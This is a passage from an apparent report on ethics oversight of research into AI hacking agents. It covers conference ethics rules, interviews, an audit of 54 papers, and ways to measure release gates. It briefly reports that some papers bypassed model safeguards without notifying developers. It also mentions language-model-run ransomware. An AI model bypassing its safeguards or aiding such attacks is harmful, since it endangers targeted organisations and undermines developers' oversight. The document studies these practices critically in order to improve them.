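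The committee can ask for explanations, missing evidence or changes to the text, but it has little time for anything more. Under its 2026 rules, USENIX gives authors a week to answer reviewers and at most two weeks to make changes after a conditional acceptance. A team that had warned nobody couldn't fit a 90-day disclosure period into that time, so the chairs would have to reject the paper or accept a promise to disclose.

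Chairs have occasionally published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics, as with Encore, a 2015 study of internet censorship that raised concerns about risks to users in countries with repressive governments. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed liked this openness, while others thought it set a bad precedent. Copies on preprint servers often lack the statement, so many readers never see it.

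A committee can also miss a paper because it normally sees only those that reviewers flag, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may not notice an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested checking a random sample of the unflagged papers. This would take little effort and would show how many problems reviewers overlook.

### The first year of compulsory ethics sections

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report that the requirement surprised many authors, and that the organisers rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of two cycles, mainly for missing ethics sections.

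In their message, the program chairs reported 350 administrative rejections among the year's 2,385 submissions (14.7%), with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The figure of over 20% is therefore right for the first cycle if it had fewer than 1,225 submissions, which is plausible because that is about half the total. The second-cycle rate would then be about 9% or lower.

The cause is harder to establish from these numbers. The chairs say the 350 papers broke the submission policies, which also cover matters such as anonymity and page limits. The year before, USENIX (2024) rejected 100 papers for breaking the policies and counted 2,176 valid ones, a rate of 4.4%. At that rate, it would have rejected about 105 papers in 2025. Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS’25 Statistics*, report 58 such rejections and 1,311 valid submissions, or 4.2%. New rules probably explain most of the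 jump at USENIX, but the organisers introduced an open-science requirement at the same time, so missing ethics sections may not account for all of it.

The wording of the rules may have contributed. In August 2024, USENIX (2024) summarised the changes as new ethics guidelines and an extra page for discussing ethics and open science. Some authors could have thought the page was optional. In later instructions, USENIX listed two separate, compulsory sections among the changes, some of which had been made since the first cycle. USENIX also told authors to discuss ethics even if they thought it didn't apply to them.

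Administrative rejections of this kind are poor evidence about whether research is ethical, because a paper could be rejected for a missing heading while a harmful project that was formatted correctly went on to review.

### What researchers think of the rules

The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed described four kinds of goals for ethics rules: preventing harm to the outside world, raising awareness among security researchers as a group, guiding individual authors and reviewers, and protecting the field's reputation. Two interviewees thought the conferences had already achieved these goals, and they were also the only two who didn't mention changing how the research community thinks. People who care only about stopping harmful papers may reasonably think a committee that can reject papers is enough.

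A compulsory ethics section is mainly meant to reach authors who don't realise they have an ethical problem. More than half of the interviewees said writing the section helped them reflect, and one interviewee had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. But a former or current program chair said almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement, mainly because of the rejections. Others doubted that a paper on a topic like the mathematics of encryption needed one.

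Hantke and colleagues consider lack of education a major obstacle. Only seven of the 20 interviewees reported any ethics training, and the share may be lower among researchers generally, because people who agree to talk about ethics for an hour are probably more interested in it than most. Conferences tend to leave the teaching to universities. Interviewees wanted guidance for particular research methods and examples from real papers, which would help the university team more than general principles. However, one junior researcher admitted that they wouldn't read such material before writing the ethics section.

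The rules also keep changing. Half of the interviewees complained that the same conference changed its guidelines from year to year. For 2025, USENIX let authors follow other procedures as long as they read its guidelines, but for 2026 they had to follow its stakeholder analysis or justify an alternative. A doctoral project can last longer than two versions of the rules. One senior interviewee said that chairs ran too many experiments without evaluating them.

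Two junior interviewees mentioned copying standard phrases from other papers or using language models to write the section. A senior interviewee compared overly strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. This is a serious worry because a model can produce an empty version of the team's statement in seconds and would probably list the stakeholders quite well. Using a model to polish the wording does little harm if the authors have already done the thinking, but reviewers can't easily tell whether they have.

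Some interviewees suggested a checklist, and Hantke and colleagues think a short one could let authors certify that their work raises no ethical issues. That would prevent some accidental rejections, but ticking a box takes even less effort than generating a paragraph. Conferences would do better to ask for facts that authors can support with records, such as the date of each warning, the recipient's name and any objection from a colleague. The committee could then ask to see the emails for a few papers, with identifying details removed.

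These interviews can't show how common any of the opinions are. The sample is small and includes only people connected to the leading conferences, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on those conferences because of an ethics dispute.

### Review after the work is done

By the time a committee sees the university team's paper, the agent exists and several people have copies of the code. The committee can't prevent any harm the experiments have already caused. It may not be able to delay publication either, because USENIX lets authors post preprints and give talks during review.

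Suppose the team followed its own timetable for the second cycle of USENIX Security 2026 and sent its warnings on 29 January, a week before the submission deadline. It would publish the headline result on 28 February, receive reviewers' questions between 16 and 23 April, publish the method description on 29 April, and receive the chairs' decision on 14 May. If the chairs rejected the paper as too dangerous, the method would already have been public for 15 days.

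The team can avoid this by holding back the method description until the decision arrives. Two weeks is a short wait for an opinion from people with no stake in the paper. The team should wait only for the ethical judgement, though, because a rejection for lack of originality does not justify keeping useful information from defenders.

Rejection also doesn't stop a team from publishing elsewhere. Two interviewees largely dismissed this concern because papers in lesser venues have little impact and do little for a career. That gives academics a reason to care about rejection, but criminals don't care where a method was published. Rejecting a paper can therefore protect the conference's reputation without making the hospital any safer.

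The prospect of rejection may still influence research before it begins. Paschal Amusuo, who co-wrote the guide to stakeholder analysis, told Help Net Security that many researchers, himself included, used to consider risks only when writing the paper. He thinks the new rules push them to do so while planning, which is plausible, though he offers no measurements. USENIX has at least closed one loophole by declaring it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain how others could avoid it.

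### Earlier review and shared boards

As with the H5N1 papers, the most direct remedy is to have someone review the plan. A reviewer who saw the university team's project before it started could have asked for an agent that works only against the test network. That restriction would have been much easier to build in at the start than to add to finished code.

Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity to advise them. Their concern is reasonable. If teams had asked for advice beforehand on one in ten of the 2,385 submissions, a committee of 15 would have had about 240 plans to read, or 16 each, on top of the finished papers. However, an earlier advice service closed for lack of interest. One explanation was that the authors who most need advice don't realise it. A voluntary service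 would therefore help conscientious teams but miss many others.

Researchers could make the early step more formal by recording their plan before starting (*pre-registration*), as in Tier 0 of Failure-First's framework. Hantke and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Dirksen and colleagues for federated review boards that would carry out such early reviews. For attack research, the plan should probably stay confidential, since a public one could give criminals ideas. The board would also need to review the work again before publication, because plans change and an agent may turn out far more capable than expected.

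Hantke and colleagues also asked about a single ethics committee for all four leading conferences. Interviewees rated the idea 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them to ignore feasibility. The conferences have separate management and tight schedules, and it is unclear who would pay for the committee or answer for its decisions.

There is still a good argument for a shared ethics committee. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one conference and accepted at another. The unilateralist's curse applies to conferences as well as teams. If each of the four conferences independently fails to stop 30% of dangerous papers, a team that keeps resubmitting one has a 76% chance of getting it accepted somewhere. With a single shared committee that has the same failure rate, the chance is 30%.

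The drawback of a shared committee is that its mistaken refusals become final. If four conferences each wrongly block 10% of safe papers independently, the chance that all four block the same one is 0.01%, but a shared committee with that error rate would block 10% from all four. Security research has often embarrassed powerful companies, so a committee with that much control would need to allow appeals to people who hadn't taken part in the first decision. It would also need members with different backgrounds. Interviewees strongly supported adding outside ethics experts, and two spoke approvingly of how USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025.

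Hantke and colleagues recommend a weaker body that would set common policies, produce teaching material and advise on difficult projects at the design stage, leaving each conference to judge its own papers. They have started a public wiki of existing policies as a first step. Such a body seems the most realistic option. It would give authors stable rules, though a team could still take a rejected paper to the next conference. The body could reduce that problem by letting committees share their ethical objections in confidence, so the next committee would at least know what to ask.

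## What the procedures achieve in practice

Conference rules, charters and sign-off are all based on the assumption that researchers who have to think about harm will then act to reduce it. For hacking agents, the best check on that assumption is the audit by Happe and Cito, who compared the discussion of misuse in 54 papers with the steps the researchers reported taking against it.

### How the audit worked

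Happe and Cito looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an agent that chooses and carries out attacks, and whose authors had tested it. They included agents that ask a person to approve each command, but excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of published research, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so they also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early papers on hacking agents. That added another 19.

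Happe and Cito assessed 54 papers on eleven dimensions. Ten correspond to something in the 2026 conference rules, and they added one on future models. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers from the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. They don't report how often the scorers agreed. They co-wrote five of the papers they assessed, but they published the scores for each paper so that others can check them.

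| Dimension | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 in a separate section, 17 elsewhere in the text, 17 none |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | 30 with two or more stakeholders, 24 with one |
| Harms and benefits | 4 with an explicit weighing and a decision, 20 with both mentioned, 30 with neither or only one |
| Dual use | 19 with a concrete example, 12 with a mention, 23 with nothing |
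| Better models in future | 2 with added harm considered, 7 with only benefits, 45 with nothing |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 with two or more measures, 31 with one, 5 with none |
| Ethics board | 1 with a screening, 9 with none although one might have helped, 44 not applicable |
| New software flaws | 1 with a flaw found and disclosed, 53 with none found |
| Safeguard bypasses | 9 with an undisclosed bypass, 3 with a model chosen for its weak safeguards, 42 not applicable |
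| Release | 21 with public code, 6 with only the attack prompts, 4 with access withheld or restricted for security, 23 with no statement |
| Advice to defenders | 4 with advice specific to AI attackers, 13 with general advice, 37 with none |

### Recognising misuse and acting on it

Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledge that someone could misuse their agent, but only eight papers (15%) report a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito count three kinds of mitigation: disclosing a flaw or a safeguard bypass to someone who can fix it, withholding or restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

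This gap of about four to one depends heavily on the definition. If general advice such as hardening a server also counts, 18 papers, or a third, include a mitigation. Happe and Cito also tried the most generous reading they could defend, counting every unreleased agent as deliberately withheld and anyone who protected their laboratory as having recognised the danger. On that reading, 52 papers show recognition and 38 show mitigation. This is surely too generous, because researchers also keep code private when it is messy or they want to use it for another paper.

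The 15% figure may be too generous for another reason. Fang and colleagues' 2024 paper is among the eight because they withheld their prompt, although a competent programmer could write a replacement. The audit records whether authors took such steps, but nobody has measured whether the steps worked.

Authors were much better at protecting their experiments. 91% of the papers describe at least one measure, such as an isolated network or a person who approves commands. These measures prevent accidents, but a criminal who downloads the agent can remove the approval step or approve every attack.

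Only four papers (7%) explicitly weigh harms against benefits and conclude that the work should go ahead. The usual justification, given in 39 papers, is that skilled testers are scarce or that more people should be able to test their security. The second reason needs more defence than it usually gets, because an agent that lets more people test networks also lets more people attack them.

Nine papers (17%) describe bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reports telling the developer. Three papers report contact with a developer about dangerous capabilities, so it was possible to reach one. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a by-product of getting the agent to work. The failure to notify developers is probably the easiest failing to correct, since a charter can require an email to the developer before submission.

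### Papers with and without a release

Half of the papers came with code or attack prompts. Happe and Cito compared these 27 with the other 27, which they call "withheld".

| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Authors recognise dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Concrete mitigation | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Concrete mitigation or general advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

These figures don't establish that people who publish their code think harder about misuse, because only four of the "withheld" papers cite security as the reason and the other 23 don't mention availability at all. In those four, withholding or restricting the agent was also the only concrete mitigation, so the middle row compares advice and disclosure with non-release.

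Happe and Cito did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability *p* of a difference at least this large if the two variables were unrelated. For their counts, *p* is about 0.10 for recognising dual use and 0.39 for the bottom row. Researchers usually want *p* below 0.05, so the table is weak evidence about people who release code.

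They used the test to compare papers whose authors recognise dual use with papers whose authors don't. Of the 31 papers whose authors do, 16 (52%) offer at least general advice to defenders, compared with 2 of the other 23 (9%; *p* = 0.001). Concrete mitigations appear in 7 of the 31 (23%) and 1 of the 23 (4%), a difference that is not significant (*p* = 0.12). This doesn't show that recognising dual use makes no difference, because with twice as many papers and the same percentages, *p* would be about 0.01.

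Even the significant result doesn't show that recognising a danger leads people to address it. The two may appear together because a longer ethics section has room both to mention misuse and to recommend patching. Such general advice also takes little effort, since almost any paper about hacking can give it.

### What the audit leaves out

Authors may do more than they report. A team could have warned a model developer by telephone and left the call out of the paper for lack of space. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that published papers rarely reveal the deeper reasoning behind ethical decisions. Authors may also do less than they report, since a paragraph about restricted access doesn't prove that anyone checks the applicants.

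The larger gap is that an audit of published papers misses those that never appeared. Suppose ten teams build equally dangerous agents, five of them need sign-off, and the signatories stop four of those five. An auditor would find six papers, one of them from a team with sign-off. If that paper were no better than the other five, sign-off would look useless even though it had stopped four releases.

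Happe and Cito also didn't record which teams had a charter or needed sign-off, so their data can't show whether either helps. They don't test the 2026 conference rules either, because most of the papers are older. They list only one of the 54 as a paper from the four leading security conferences, and it appeared in 2024. Researchers could therefore use their audit as a baseline for later papers.

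They predict that the gap will persist under the new rules. A team that attacks an isolated laboratory with known techniques has no human subjects to protect and no new flaw to disclose, so it can satisfy most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and harms. They want conferences to ask about the conditions of release and about help for defenders. The prediction seems plausible, since the researchers in their sample already write about ethics more than most security researchers do. About 68% of the hacking-agent papers have some ethics statement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues, using somewhat different criteria, found ethics statements in only 27% of security papers generally.

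### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to submit a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

Most authors complied, but their statements were brief. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was just "Not applicable". The longest, for the paper that introduced GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, which the rules allowed if their work was theoretical or very general. The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications.

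Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms, using synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues admit that this measure is crude, because an author can praise a medical use without using any of the listed words. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found the same tendency. Some authors left out harms altogether.

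*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed NeurIPS authors about their broader impact statements. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Still, 16% had asked someone outside the team for help, and some of those who supported the requirement valued thinking about impact more than the written statement.

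Ashurst and colleagues attributed much of the brevity to weak incentives. Authors had to include a statement, but it didn't have to meet any quality standard, so writing a minimal one was both easiest and safest. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst and colleagues thought a single year with little guidance was too short to judge what such a requirement could achieve.

The NeurIPS experiment suggests that a conference can get nearly all authors to write some kind of statement by requiring one. It gives no evidence that authors changed what they released, because nobody recorded what they would have released without the requirement.

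### Studying the 2026 conference rules

No published study seems to compare papers from before and after the 2026 rules, and Hantke and colleagues found little empirical evaluation of conference ethics procedures in general. USENIX Security offers good conditions for such a study because its ethics section was optional in 2024, compulsory in 2025 and 2026, and is optional again for 2027, though USENIX still strongly encourages it.

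Researchers therefore have periods before and during the requirement, and will soon have one after it. It would be better for them to count concrete mitigations, using a definition like Happe and Cito's, and ask authors for evidence of them. Counting ethics sections isn't enough, because authors will include a compulsory section whether or not they care about ethics. Hantke and colleagues ended their count of ethics terms in 2024 for this reason.

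If mitigations become more common under the requirement and stay common in 2027, authors have probably formed a habit. One researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed already uses their own reflections for the 2025 conference as a starting point for later papers. If mitigations become less common again in 2027, the requirement probably worked only while the organisers enforced it. If mitigations never become more common, the requirement mostly just added text to papers.

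Other changes could also affect the result. USENIX introduced its open-science requirement at the same time, so authors may publish more code for reasons unrelated to ethics. Because USENIX allows ethical exceptions to that requirement, a study should distinguish code withheld for a stated security reason from code that is missing without explanation. It should also track a conference whose rules changed less, because better models and news of attacks could make authors at every conference more careful.

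Hacking-agent papers alone may be too few for such a study. Researchers would need about 120 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in concrete mitigations from 15% to 30%. Happe and Cito found 54 in three and a half years, although the field is growing quickly.

### Measures for a release gate

An organisation can keep records of its own *release gate* (the whole procedure a team must pass before publishing) without waiting for such a study. Five measures are fairly easy to collect, but each can be misleading.

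The most obvious measure of what sign-off achieves is the share of proposed releases that the signatories change or refuse. If they approve everything as submitted, they may be signing without reading, or the charter may be deterring teams from proposing dangerous releases. A high share is also ambiguous, because a team that expects objections can add something reckless to its proposal to give up later. Keeping the first and final versions of each proposal lets an outsider judge whether the changes mattered.

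The organisation can also test its signatories with proposals that outside experts have already rated for danger. If the signatories miss two of 20 dangerous ones, their estimated error rate is 10%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%, but that is still better than a guess. The organisation has to keep secret which proposals are tests, because signatories would read those more carefully.

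Time to decision measures how long sign-off delays the team, and defenders too if a warning has to wait. A short time may mean an efficient panel or a careless one. The average can also leave out unanswered proposals. If signatories decide three proposals in a week each and leave two unanswered for 100 days, the average for completed decisions is still one week. The organisation should report the age of every open proposal alongside the average, and count separately any days spent waiting for the team to answer a question.

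Counting fixes made before publication comes closer to measuring what the gate is for. For an ordinary flaw, the organisation can check whether the vendor released a patch in time. However, a team that finds many trivial flaws will count more fixes than one that finds a single serious flaw, and the vendor may already have been working on a patch. The measure also fails for most hacking agents, because only one of the 54 papers in the audit reports a new software flaw and the others had no patch to count. The university team could instead count the developers that changed their monitoring after its warning, including only changes that affected the agent when the team reran it.

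Later misuse matters most and is the hardest to measure. Happe and colleagues report that July 2026 brought both the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model and the attack on Thailand's finance ministry. Even when investigators identify the tool, they can't easily tell whether the attacker would have managed with another one. Attackers can also have a model rewrite published code until nobody recognises it.

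A small organisation that knows of no misuse of its releases has only weak evidence that misuse is rare. After 20 releases with no known misuse, the true share of releases that are misused could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), even if the organisation would have heard of every case.

The last measure is how often the organisation reverses a decision. Releases are much harder to reverse than refusals, so the count will mostly reveal excessive caution. A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong, since the signatories might refuse to release a technique in March and allow it in September because another group has published it. The organisation should record what changed and whether the first decision was right given what the signatories knew at the time. If it never reverses anything, someone should check whether it reviews its decisions.

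### A before-and-after comparison for the worked case

The university team releases too little to compare one year with the next, but it can compare each release with the plan for it. On the day the agent first works, the team writes down what it would publish if nobody could object, and gives the dated plan to someone outside the project. After publication, that person compares it with what the team published and asks who prompted each change.

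| Output | Original plan | Actual release | Who prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | With the paper | On day 30, with advice on patching | National cybersecurity agency |
| Method description | With the paper | On day 90, with signs that help defenders recognise an attack | Hospital adviser |
| Code | On the open internet | To a few vetted organisations | Colleague with a veto |

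The last column matters because the charter and sign-off may not have caused every change. If a conference reviewer had asked for the advice on patching, the team might have added it without any charter. The comparison can also underestimate their effect, since a team that knows it will face five signatories may write a cautious plan from the start. Recording the plan before the team reads the charter would help, but a team can do this only once.

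Several teams together could run a better test. Suppose 12 teams at different universities each produce four outputs a year. In the first year they only keep records. At the start of the second, six teams chosen by lot adopt the charter and sign-off, and the other six wait another year. Two outside experts then judge whether each output came with a concrete mitigation, using evidence such as emails to developers, but without seeing the date or the team's name.

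Suppose the experts find that each group had mitigations for 4 of its 24 outputs in the first year, and that in the second year the teams with a gate had 12 and the teams without one had 8. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the gate would appear to have added eight mitigations. But the teams without a gate also gained four, perhaps because of new conference rules, so only the other four are plausibly due to the gate. Even those are uncertain, because a difference between 12 and 8 out of 24 could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.38). The study would need more teams or more years, especially since outputs from the same team tend to resemble each other.

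The teams should choose the main measure before they start, or they could pick whichever one improved. Later misuse would be a poor choice, because 48 outputs a year would probably lead to too few known attacks to compare. Teams should also register every project when it begins, so that refused releases stay in the data. A year after each refusal, someone should check whether another group has published the same thing and whether the team's own code has leaked.
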